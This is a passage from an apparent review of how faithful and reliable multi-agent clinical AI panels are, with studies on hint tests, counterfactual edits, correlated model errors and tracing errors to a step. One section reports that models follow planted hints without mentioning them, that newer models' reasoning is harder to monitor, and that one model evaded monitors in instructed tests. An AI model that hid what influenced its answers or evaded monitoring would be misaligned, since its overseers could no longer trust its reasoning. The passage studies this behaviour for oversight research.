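Testing faithfulness requires changing something and running the model again. One way is to add a hint to the question and, when the answer changes, check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Afolabi and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions, then repeated them with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B". The models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in about half the cases, but still followed it 80% of the time.

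If a model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning, the reasoning is almost certainly incomplete. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the reasoning is complete, because a model that mentions every planted hint may still leave out other influences. If the answer doesn't change, the test gives no information about faithfulness.

Reasoning that mentions an influence may still not show that the model followed it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, point out that a model can note a user's preference once, then argue for it throughout without recording any decision to go along with it. They therefore counted how often 15 open models recorded that decision when given cues about the user's outlook, such as political leaning. Some cues were in the user's message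 and others were in text returned by a software tool, such as a set of emails. Although the wording was identical, all 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

None of these cues was medical. But clinical agents also retrieve records through tools, so a suggestion in an old clinic note might influence a specialist's opinion without appearing in its report.

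### Altering the evidence or the reasoning

Researchers can also remove the evidence that the reasoning cites. Afolabi and colleagues had each model quote a passage from the question for every step of its reasoning, then blanked out one passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

The researchers edited the question, although the paper describes this as removing reasoning steps. The result therefore shows how often a cited finding was necessary for the answer, not whether the model used its written argument. A finding can also matter without being necessary. If a rash and a blood test both point to the same disease, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used both.

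The paper also claims that removing steps "improved predictions more often than it harmed them", but this compares rates in groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT initially had 92 answers right and eight wrong, so correcting a large share of the eight could still change fewer answers than spoiling a small share of the 92. Average accuracy fell slightly for all three models, which suggests that removing steps spoiled more answers than it corrected.

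Xu and colleagues altered both the question and the reasoning. In the questions, they changed one clinical detail, such as "reports fever" to "does not report fever". In 72.9% of cases across 11 open models, the reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same. For example, when "acute mountain sickness" was changed to "chronic mountain sickness", one model kept discussing the acute form.

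Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions, and in 98.5% of them, neither the change in wording nor the change in context clearly required a different answer. The evidence against the models is that their written reasoning rarely mentioned the new detail, although a model could have taken it into account without writing it down.

The researchers then cut the reasoning short, deleted a step or substituted a key word, and had the model continue from the altered text. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points in 11 of the 14 models tested this way. The models still had the question, so they could have solved it again from the beginning. Nine open models also did about as well when they answered without writing any reasoning.

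Most of these models were small, and all the questions were multiple choice. Written reasoning does sometimes affect the answer, since it clearly improved a single model's exam score in the *MedAgentBoard* comparison. A model is more likely to depend on its written steps when it can't reach the answer without them.

### Answering subquestions separately

In 2023, researchers mainly at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested whether splitting a question makes the answer depend more on the written steps. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared three methods on 1,200 general-knowledge and reasoning questions:

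- **Chain of thought:** the model reasons step by step, then answers.
- **Subquestions in one context:** the model writes simpler questions and answers them in a single piece of text, with the original question in view.
- **Subquestions in separate contexts:** the model writes the subquestions, and a fresh call to the model answers each one without seeing the original question. A final call receives the original question with the list of subquestions and answers.

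For example, to decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, one call gives the year for The Shins (1996), another gives the year for Paramore (2004), and the final call compares the two years.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **86.0%** | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | **20.5** |
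| Answers that changed after a mistake entered the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | **33.6%** |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | **9.2** |

Using separate contexts gave the best results on all three tests of faithfulness. Accuracy was about four points lower than with chain of thought, but still higher than the 79.7% the model scored with worked examples and no written reasoning. In another test, where the correct option in every worked example was "A", the three methods hardly differed.

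Isolation helps because the calls that gather facts don't receive the user's suggestion. If the user writes "I think the correct answer is B", that sentence can't affect the date returned by the call that looks up when The Shins formed. The final call can give an answer that doesn't follow from the dates, which may be why a wrong suggestion still lowered the score by 9.2 points.

Answering subquestions in one context did not protect against the wrong suggestion, which did more damage there than with chain of thought. This matters for medical panels because most give every specialist the whole case. A "radiologist" and a "cardiologist" that both read "query heart failure" in the referral letter have different instructions but the same hint. To reproduce the isolation in this experiment, a developer would have to give the image specialist only the film and the blood specialist only the blood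 results, without the referral letter.

The experiment used only one model and no medical questions. Some subquestions also made no sense without the original question. This could easily happen in medicine too, where the meaning of a blood result often depends on the patient's other illnesses.

### Developers' reports on newer models

Since 2023, developers have trained reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about this writing. They describe different ways in which it can be unfaithful, each needing its own test:

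| What may be happening | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer and writes a justification | Plant a hint and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Writing gives the model room to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or remove the text and see whether performance falls |
| The exact wording carries a hidden code | Paraphrase the text and see whether performance falls |

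Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that reports a full set of these tests.

The disclosures suggest that reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". According to the system card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, this means the reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. OpenAI also reported that Astra can complete many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models.

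OpenAI cautions that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade them. It found no sign of a hidden code, and judged Astra less likely overall to violate safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

These tests check for misconduct and reveal little about how a model reaches a diagnosis. Models' growing ability to work without written steps seems more relevant to clinical panels. If a model can diagnose a patient directly from the case, it needs the specialists' reports less, so a panel could become more accurate as its reports became less important to the answer.

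### Replacing a specialist's report

For a panel, the most direct test is to remove or replace one specialist's report and run the synthesis step again. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the test needs a baseline. A simple measure would be:

dependence on a report = share of answers that change when the report changes − share that change when nothing does

A result near zero means that the report makes little difference by itself, perhaps because another report repeats its contents. Replacing a true report with a false one is a tougher test, but the result can be ambiguous. If the synthesis step also receives the case and its answer doesn't change, it may have ignored the report or checked it against the case and rightly rejected it.

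Developers more often report the effect on average accuracy. *MedCoAct* (2025) tested a system with a doctor agent and a pharmacist agent. Replacing the pharmacist with a basic method that looks up documents and answers from them lowered the share of correct prescriptions from 67.6% to 66.4%, and replacing both agents lowered it to 63.7%. These drops are small, but the agents may still have changed many answers, because a report could correct some and make nearly as many others wrong.

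The synthesis step may also depend on some reports much more than others. *DiscernBench* (2026), a study of panels in non-clinical institutions, found that the final model often gave a minority of specialists disproportionate weight, usually when they recommended passing the request to a higher authority. An equally weighted majority vote greatly reduced this. A reader who assumed that all the reports counted equally would often have predicted the wrong outcome.

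### Removing a finding

You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, built a test of the evidence into the panel's discussion. A triage agent chooses the specialists, and the system draws up a list of possible diagnoses. Each specialist then edits the case by removing or changing a finding, and the system measures how much the probability of a diagnosis shifts. The paper calls this shift the Counterfactual Probability Gap. In simplified form:

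gap = probability with the original finding − probability with the edited finding

Suppose a panel gives the breathless woman an 83% probability of heart failure. A specialist changes her natriuretic peptide result from low to high, which should make heart failure more likely. If the probability stays at 83%, the blood result had little effect on the estimate, even if the written opinion discusses it at length. If the probability rises to 95%, the gap is −12 percentage points, and the doctor knows that the low result counted against heart failure.

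The specialists use these gaps to challenge one another over several rounds, and a judge agent then writes the final diagnosis. You et al. tested the system with seven language models on three sets of cases. With each model, it had the highest accuracy averaged over the three sets. The gain over ordinary chain of thought was 13.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2% for a medical model called m1. But on one set of emergency cases, the medical model medgemma scored lower within the panel (22.5%) than alone with a few worked examples (26.7%).

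The gap is better evidence than a written explanation because it comes from rerunning the model, but it has some of the same limits as blanking out passages. Removing "stiff neck" from a case of meningitis may change nothing if the spinal fluid results remain, and an edit can produce a combination of findings that no real patient would have. The gap also measures a probability during the discussion, before the judge writes its diagnosis. To test whether the judge relied on a specialist's gap, a researcher would have to change the gap and run the judge again.

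Two physicians who co-authored the paper rated the panel's reasoning as more coherent and trustworthy than ordinary chain of thought, with fewer factual errors. Their ratings measure plausibility, so the evidence for faithfulness has to come from the edits.

### Questioning agents outside the discussion

A final report may also not show how a specialist's opinion developed. *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that asks an agent what it believes after each appointment in a simulated medical series. The question and answer stay out of the dialogue and the medical record, so they can't influence later appointments. Researchers can then replay the series with a different order of specialists or an extra document.

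The researchers invented a case of a child who suddenly developed severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. Doctors disagree about whether infections cause such illnesses. When the researchers asked the "pediatrician" whether an infection had triggered this one, its answers were still sceptical after the tenth appointment and neutral after the fifteenth. When they replayed the scenario and first asked for its ten most likely diagnoses, it named PANS (the sudden-onset syndrome at issue) after the second appointment and PANDAS (the form linked to streptococcal infection) by the tenth.

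The result shows that a role label can lead a model to leave a diagnosis out of its opinion as a specialist, even though it would give that diagnosis in answer to a different question. Moore and colleagues interpret this as a difference between the model's internal diagnosis and what it would report in character. That goes further than the evidence, because the model produced both answers as text on request, and a doctor could reasonably list a disputed diagnosis while doubting its cause.

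The researchers also tried six appointment orders, three times each, and found that the pediatrician's belief in an infectious cause depended on which specialists had seen the child first. Rheumatologists raised this belief most when they came early. The order is not evidence about the child's illness, so it acts much like a planted hint, and a doctor reading the final opinion would have no reason to suspect its effect. These results come from one invented case, so the size of the effect may be very different in other cases.

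### What the synthesis step should see

Developers can make the answer depend more on the reports by limiting what the synthesis step receives. *MedCoRAG* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing liver disease in which the final agent uses both patient information and the full record of the specialists' discussion. In *MedRoute* (2026), a moderator summarises the specialists' record and decides from the summary.

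A synthesis step that has the whole case can catch a specialist's mistake or use a fact that every report left out. But it can also diagnose the patient without relying on the reports, in which case they don't determine the final answer. It may also fail to check the reports properly, even with the original evidence. In a non-clinical experiment, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) found that a judge with both the evidence and the agents' reports still accepted unsupported conclusions.

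A synthesis step that sees only the reports works more like a concept bottleneck, and it loses whatever the reports omit. If the medicines specialist lists nitrofurantoin but leaves out that the woman has taken it for a year, the synthesis step has less evidence that the drug is responsible. This design also doesn't guarantee that every report affects the answer, because the synthesis step can follow one and ignore the rest. A specialist that has read the whole case can also include its own guess at the diagnosis in its report, which is a form of leakage. Restricting each specialist to its own data would reduce that risk, but would also leave each one with less context.

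For some tasks, developers can replace the final language model with a fixed rule. The headache system simply listed the signs its specialists had marked yes, so apart from coding errors, its output had to follow from their answers. A fixed rule works for listing separate signs, but a diagnosis usually requires weighing findings against each other.

As a compromise, a developer could run the synthesis step twice, once with the reports alone and once with the reports and the case, and show the doctor both answers. If the answers differed, the reports did not fully account for the second one, although a rerun would be needed to rule out random variation. If they matched, the reports were enough to produce the diagnosis, even if the second run had not relied on them. When a developer offers a panel mainly so that doctors can inspect and correct its reasoning, the reports-only answer should be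 the default, because doctors' corrections are more likely to change that answer.

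## When disagreement between specialists is evidence

The third condition is that the specialists' errors differ enough for disagreement to be informative. If they all make the same mistakes, a doctor learns little from comparing their reports, even if the final answer depends on them. How a doctor should respond to a disagreement also depends on what it is about.

### Four kinds of disagreement

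| What differs | Example | What the reviewer should do next |
|---|---|---|
| The finding | Two specialists read the same chest film. One reports a partly collapsed lung and the other reports normal lungs. | Check that both received the same film, then look at it or take a better one. |
| The rule | A headache took 40 minutes to peak. One specialist calls it thunderclap because its limit is an hour, and the other doesn't because its limit is a minute. | Compare the written criteria and choose the one that suits the purpose. Rereading the patient's notes won't help. |
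| The weight | A man has typical heart-attack pain, but his heart tracing and first blood test are normal. One specialist relies on the pain and the other on the tests. | Look for evidence that would settle it, such as a second blood test a few hours later. |
| The question | A surgical specialist advises against treatment because the patient would not survive an operation. A cancer specialist recommends treatment, meaning drugs. | Put the same question to both. They may not disagree at all. |

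A reader can tell why specialists disagree only if each specialist lists its findings and its rule separately from its conclusion. Without that separation, "heart failure likely" and "heart failure unlikely" could conflict for any of the four reasons.

Specialists can also reach the same conclusion for reasons that cannot both be true. Suppose two of them diagnose heart failure, one because the heart pumps weakly and the other because it pumps normally but is too stiff to fill properly. A vote would count this as agreement, even though at least one specialist is wrong about the heart and the two conditions call for different treatment. The doctor should handle this as a disagreement about a finding and check the ejection fraction.

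Different reasons are a good sign when they are compatible. In the headache study, both models marked systemic illness, but one cited the patient's infection and the other cited his immunosuppressive drugs.

### How correlated errors hide

Suppose two specialists answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is wrong with probability e. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong with probability e². If the errors tend to occur together, the probability rises above e² by an amount called the covariance. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by e(1 − e), the variance of each specialist's errors, so

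P(both wrong) = e² + ρe(1 − e)

The table applies this to 1,000 patients when each specialist is wrong 20% of the time.

| | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 736 |
| Only the first wrong | 160 | 64 |
| Only the second wrong | 160 | 64 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 136 |

Of the first specialist's 200 errors, disagreement with the second exposes 160 (80%) when their errors are independent, but only 64 (32%) when the correlation is 0.6. In general, the share exposed is (1 − e)(1 − ρ), where e is each specialist's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

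Agreement is also less reassuring when errors are correlated. With independent errors, the specialists agree on 680 patients and are wrong about 40 of those, or about 6%. With correlated errors, they agree on 872 and are wrong about 136, or about 16%, which is not much better than the 20% error rate of a single specialist.

A hospital could easily overlook correlated errors if it sends only the disagreements to a second reader. She will find the first specialist wrong in half of them whether or not the specialists' errors are correlated. To detect the correlation, the hospital also has to check a sample of the cases where the specialists agree.

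Specialists can make correlated errors because they share training data, as the five networks that mapped each retinal scan did. Their errors can also be correlated because some cases are hard for all of them. For example, a blurred film may mislead two networks that share no training data.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. They used general-knowledge questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

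Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed, so buying two leading models from different suppliers may give a hospital less protection than it expects. Some of the overlap may come from plausible wrong options or mistakes in the answer key.

The 60% is how often the two models' answers match when both are wrong. It is not a value of ρ, which depends on how often both models are wrong.

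*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so a reader who saw every answer would nearly always have seen the correct one but had no reliable way to identify it.

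The medical evidence is more mixed. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports 12 comparisons of a three-model group with its best member. The group's accuracy ranged from 2.9 percentage points lower to 0.6 points higher, and in 11 of the 12 comparisons the group did worse on a measure called "dangerous overconfidence". Correlated errors would produce results like these, but so would a weak model outvoting a strong one with a third model's help.

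In clinical genetics, models often failed on the same examples but gave different wrong answers. *CGBench* (2025) reports that most pairs of models gave the same answer on 40% to 60% of examples, but were both right or both wrong on 85% to 96%. Such disagreement is a good reason to distrust the answers, but the correct one might not be among them.

*Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) tests 12 models on 211 mistakes from medical conversations that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had reproduced and medical experts had confirmed. The 12 models rarely all passed or all failed the same question, so a second model could have exposed many of these mistakes.

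The doctor's errors may also overlap with the system's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that language models learn largely from text written by people and may absorb the habits of thought that mislead clinicians. It recommends that hospitals measure the overlap by giving clinicians and models the same cases.

### What a role label changes

A role label can change which facts a model uses, as it did for the "pediatrician" in the simulated appointments, but it doesn't add to the model's knowledge. Two roles played by the same model may therefore disagree even though they share every gap in that knowledge.

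Farhad Abtahi, a researcher at Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, makes the same argument about training biases in the institute's interview *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026). The interview leaves open how much a label changes the pattern of errors.

Comparisons of panels give only indirect evidence. Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, compared a version of Tang and colleagues' role-labelled panel with a vote among agents given identical instructions. The panel's F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 3.1 points lower than the vote's with Llama-3.1-70B, 1.5 points higher with GPT-OSS-20B and 7.2 points higher with Gemma-3-27B. These gains can't be attributed to the labels, because the panel's agents also revised their answers after reading one another's opinions, and the printed instructions for that step identify the agents by number instead of specialty.

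*Beyond the Individual* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had to question a simulated patient before diagnosing. The model was right 25.6% of the time by itself and 39.6% when it wrote out its reasoning. Two role-labelled panels, from Kim, Park and colleagues and from Tang and colleagues, scored 25.7% and 39.2%. Neither panel did better than the single model with written reasoning, a result similar to that of the *MedAgentBoard* comparison.

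These figures all measure accuracy, and the members of a panel could make different errors from each other without the panel being more accurate. A direct test would keep the model, the cases and the number of calls the same, replace "cardiologist" and "neurologist" with "doctor 1" and "doctor 2", and count how often both were wrong on the same case under each set of names.

### Building in real differences

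Training specialists separately can give them different knowledge. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes HetMedAgent, which combines GPT-4o with two purpose-built networks. One network interprets written reports of heart ultrasounds, and the other interprets images of electrocardiograms (ECGs), the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Each was trained on about 10,000 examples of the type of input it interprets.

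The researchers tested how well the system predicted hospital admission for heart disease, its cause and its severity in 613 cases. GPT-4o alone had an average AUROC of 0.671. Adding the ultrasound specialist raised this to 0.752, adding the ECG specialist instead raised it to 0.734, and adding both raised it to 0.798. The gain from adding both is close to the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the specialists contribute mostly different information. Tang and colleagues' panel averaged 0.755 with the same patient data.

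HetMedAgent's measure of disagreement is less convincing. The system converts each specialist's report into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates

conflict = (1 − similarity) / 2

Similarity runs from −1 to 1, so conflict runs from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues support the measure with two constructed examples in which it distinguishes a change of wording from a real conflict. But an ultrasound report describes the heart's structure and pumping, while an ECG report describes its electrical activity, so two accurate reports can differ in meaning without contradicting each other.

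The system is also supposed to give less weight to a specialist that conflicts with the others, by making each weight proportional to confidence × (1 − conflict). With two specialists, both have the same conflict score, so the (1 − conflict) factor cancels out. If their confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, the weights are 57% and 43% however much they disagree. So in the heart study, conflict could not affect these weights, though it could still help send a case to a clinician.

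The system flagged 114 of the 613 cases (18.6%) for a clinician, and it was more accurate on the cases it kept. That is good evidence that the flag identifies hard cases. But the flag combines three things: disagreement between the specialists, their confidence, and the consistency of the written reasoning. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the disagreement contributed.

The specialists in Chen and colleagues' system, Aegle, all run on DeepSeek-V3.2, but they work in parallel without reading one another's opinions. Aegle first questions the patient and records the facts. It then freezes the record, each specialist proposes diagnoses from it, and an aggregator combines the proposals. When the researchers removed the separation between specialists, the clinical reasoning score of the resulting notes, graded mainly by another language model, fell by 12.3 points on one set of cases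 and 10.6 on another.

Keeping specialists apart stops one from copying another's mistake, but it can't protect them from an error in the shared record or a gap in the shared model. Chen and colleagues also report that the specialists may repeat one another's recommendations, which a reader could mistake for independent support. Aegle consulted an average of only 1.4 specialists per round, so in many rounds there was probably just one opinion and no chance of disagreement.

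MEDLEY relies on variety among the models. Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2025), in *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY*, gave 12 invented cases to more than 30 language models from different developers and countries. The system lists a diagnosis as primary if at least 30% of the models propose it, as an alternative if 10% to 29% do, and as a minority view if fewer do. The doctor can see all three groups, with notes on where each model came from.

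The results don't support using a model's region of origin to predict whether it will recognise diseases that other models miss. In a case of familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease, European models mentioned the condition an average of 2.0 times each and American models 5.6 times. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that how training data is selected matters more than where a developer is based.

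The paper treats high agreement as a sign of a well-established diagnosis, but in its table, the leading diagnosis differs from the name of the case in all five cases with agreement of 85% or more. For example, 95% of the models agreed on congestive heart failure in the case named "sarcoidosis", and 90% agreed on post-traumatic stress disorder in the case named "Wilson's disease". The models may have named a complication instead of its cause, or the table may contain mistakes, but these could also be examples of false consensus. The paper reports how often the models agreed, but not how often they were right.

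### Keep, refuse or neutral

CAMP, a panel built by Lu and colleagues, records disagreement about each possible diagnosis separately. A model in the role of attending physician reads the hospital notes and a list of candidate diagnoses, provisionally accepts or rejects each one, and recruits three specialists suited to the case. Each specialist votes to keep or refuse each diagnosis, or stays neutral, and gives a quotation from the notes, a confidence score and a reason.

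The votes determine what happens next:

- If every specialist that takes a side takes the same one, and they outnumber the neutral votes, the system follows them.
- If they take the same side but don't outnumber the neutral votes, or if everyone is neutral, the attending physician's provisional decision stands.
- If at least one specialist votes keep and another votes refuse, the attending physician reads their arguments and decides.

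One of the paper's cases is a 65-year-old man who had drunk vodka at midnight and at 4 a.m. He was unsteady, walking with his feet wide apart and stumbling to the right. Scans showed no normal flow in the right vertebral artery, which supplies the back of the brain, and narrowing of the left carotid artery.

| Candidate diagnosis | Neurologist | Vascular surgeon | Addiction specialist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
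| Unsteadiness, probably from alcohol | Keep | Refuse | Keep | Conflict; accepted after review |
| Blocked right vertebral artery | Keep | Keep | Neutral | Accepted |
| Narrowed left carotid artery | Keep | Keep | Neutral | Accepted |
| Bleeding under the skull on the left | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Rejected |

All four results match the hospital's diagnoses. In the first row, the specialists disagreed about which evidence should count more. The surgeon relied on the stumble to the right, which fitted the blocked artery, and the addiction specialist relied on the timing of the drinks. The attending physician found the timing more persuasive. But the addiction specialist's quotation gives only the time of the drinking, so a reviewer should check the notes for when the unsteadiness began.

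In another case, the specialists agreed that the notes described a large aneurysm at the front left of the brain, but disagreed about what the notes had to state to support a diagnosis. Two specialists kept "left MCA aneurysm", which names the middle cerebral artery, and the third rejected it because the notes didn't name that artery. The attending physician correctly accepted the diagnosis. The researchers had removed phrases that gave diagnoses away, so they may have caused this disagreement by deleting the artery's name.

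Lu and colleagues tested CAMP on 2,000 sets of notes from a Boston hospital. The table shows F1 scores.

| Underlying model | Single model | Best other method | CAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.7 | 85.8 | **87.5** |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8 | 76.5 | **82.2** |
| Gemma-3-27B | 81.1 | **85.6** | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.0 | not tested | **91.3** |

The gain over a single model was smallest with GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four. With Llama, a plain majority vote came within two points of CAMP and used 40% as many tokens. In a separate test on 200 cases, increasing the panel from one specialist to three raised F1 from 64.8 to 69.0, but panels of up to seven did no better. Extra specialists would add little if they shared the same model's mistakes, but Lu and colleagues suggest instead that three already cover the relevant viewpoints.

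The paper uses a case of mastitis, a breast inflammation, to illustrate the value of reviewing conflicts. Two specialists rejected the diagnosis because there was no fever or abscess, and one kept it because of redness and swelling. The attending physician also kept it, which matched the hospital record. This shows that the review can preserve a correct minority opinion. To judge whether it usually does, a reader would also need to know how many times it overruled a correct majority. The paper also doesn't report how often contested diagnoses were wrong compared with agreed ones, which is the most direct measure of whether disagreement is evidence.

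### When disagreement is noise

Disagreement may reflect the system more than the patient. Lu and colleagues found that small changes in instructions could alter predictions in complex cases. Models can also be biased towards answering yes or no. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. Models often found the relevant passage but gave both notes the same verdict, and the same model could lean towards yes in one language and no in another. Two specialists running on different models might therefore quote the same sentence but reach different verdicts because of their models' biases.

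A specialist may also vote on something outside its field. CAMP's neutral option partly addresses this. If the addiction specialist had been forced to vote on the carotid artery, a vote to refuse would have created a conflict that gave the doctor no information about the artery. Lu and colleagues claim that three options make votes more informative than two, which is plausible, but they didn't test the same panel without the neutral option.

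Abstention also means something different when the specialists share a model. The addiction specialist stayed neutral on the arteries because of its role, although the same model had just assessed them in the role of neurologist. A neutral vote may therefore reflect the model's instructions rather than a gap in its knowledge. A model that doesn't detect such gaps will also vote when it should abstain.

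An engineer can estimate the remaining noise by rewording a specialist's instructions without changing its specialty and running the case again. If the "cardiologist" changes its vote in 15% of cases and differs from the "neurologist" in 17%, the difference in specialty probably explains little of their disagreement. The unstable cases may still deserve a doctor's attention, because an answer that depends on the wording of the instructions is a poor basis for treatment.

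## Tracing a wrong answer to the step that caused it

The fifth condition is that a reviewer can tell from the record which step went wrong. Even an informative disagreement doesn't show this. Researchers usually define the origin of an error as the earliest step whose correction alone would have made the final answer right. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls this the decisive error. To test a suspect step, an engineer leaves everything before it unchanged, replaces its output with the correct one and reruns the later steps. *ReCast* (2026) sets out this procedure formally. The step must also have been a mistake given the input it received. Otherwise the last step would always qualify, because replacing a wrong final answer with the right one always repairs it.

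### Repairing one step or two

Suppose the system is diagnosing the breathless woman whose daily nitrofurantoin had inflamed her lungs, and the retrieval step fetches another patient's film, which shows fluid. The image specialist correctly reports fluid on that film, and the system returns heart failure. If an engineer supplies the right film and reruns the later steps, the image output changes to inflammation and the diagnosis changes too, so the error began at retrieval. Replacing "fluid" in the image specialist's output would also have fixed the diagnosis, but that step came after retrieval and correctly read the film it was given.

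The definition is less helpful when two outputs are wrong. Suppose the system retrieves the right film, but the image specialist reports fluid and the blood specialist reports her low natriuretic peptide as high. The rule in the final step determines whether correcting one of these outputs is enough to correct the answer.

| The system reports heart failure if it finds | Answer after repairing the film reading | Answer after repairing the blood result | Answer after repairing both |
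|---|---|---|---|
| fluid and a high peptide | Right | Right | Right |
| fluid or a high peptide | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Under the "and" rule, repairing either specialist's output corrects the final answer, so the origin is whichever specialist ran first. If they ran in parallel, the choice between them is arbitrary. Under the "or" rule, neither repair is enough alone, so no step meets the definition of the origin, even though both specialists made clear mistakes.

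*DCFA* (2026) handles joint errors by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. That can work when the answer is a probability, but here the answer is yes or no, and correcting either step alone does not reduce the failure. An engineer could instead list every smallest group of corrections that repairs the answer, which would take at most seven reruns for three suspect outputs.

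Tracing only wrong answers also misses errors that happen to lead to correct ones. Suppose a man has heart failure and a high peptide level, but his film is clear, as it is in some patients. If the image specialist mistakenly reports fluid, the system correctly returns heart failure under the "and" rule. Nobody has a reason to look for the error, and correcting it would make the answer wrong, as with the offsetting errors in the breast ultrasound example. The same misreading could cause a false alarm in another patient.

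*AgentRx* (2026) instead defines the origin as the first failure from which the run could not recover. Suppose a later step was meant to compare the name on the woman's film with the name in her file, but missed the mismatch. The repair definition still places the origin at the retrieval step, while the *AgentRx* definition could place it at the missed check, and a hospital would want to fix both.

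### Where the disagreement appears

In the film mix-up, the outputs of the image specialist and the blood specialist contradict each other, although both specialists worked correctly. A doctor would probably suspect the image specialist, but retraining it would not fix the problem. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the symptom appears at step 3 of the log but the error began at step 2.

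*TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) separates an error's origin from the point where it takes effect, the first visible deviation, the later symptoms and the final failure. In the woman's case, the error began when the system retrieved the wrong film, and the clash with the blood result is only a symptom. An early error can also lead the specialists to agree. If they share a summary of her case that leaves out nitrofurantoin, there may be no disagreement to investigate.

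### Paying people to simulate repairs

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), an early experiment from outside medicine, studied how to trace errors to individual components in software that writes captions for photographs. A detector lists words for what is in the photograph. A language model turns the words into 500 likely captions without access to the photograph, and a ranker picks the caption that best fits the photograph. People judged 57.8% of the captions for 1,000 photographs satisfactory.

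The researchers wanted to know which component to improve before spending months on engineering. They paid online workers to produce the output a better component would have given. Workers corrected the word list, removed captions that were clumsy or made no sense, or chose the best caption from the ranker's top ten. The researchers then put the corrected output back into the system, ran the remaining steps and had workers judge the new captions.

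| What workers repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| The detector's word list | 68.0% |
| The language model's captions | 59.3% |
| The ranker's choice | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the ranker, and they were wrong.

Some repairs made the captions worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". With a corrected list, the language model rated a bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person instead. Correcting only the activities in the word lists lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. The drop is small enough to be chance, but accurate corrections brought no gain. The language model sometimes couldn't make a sensible sentence from the corrected words, and wrote captions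 such as "A woman holding an office".

The three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from repairing everything, but the components may not have failed independently. Photographs that either of two repairs would fix raise the sum, photographs that need both lower it, and these effects can cancel out in an average. An engineer investigating one bad caption still has to try combinations of repairs.

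The repairs cost $1,850 in total. A clinical version would cost more, because only clinicians could correct the outputs. In the retinal study, which came close to a clinical version, retraining only the first network fixed most of the wrong referrals on a new scanner. This confirmed that the first network had caused most of those errors, as the distorted tissue maps had suggested.

### Naming the agent and naming the step

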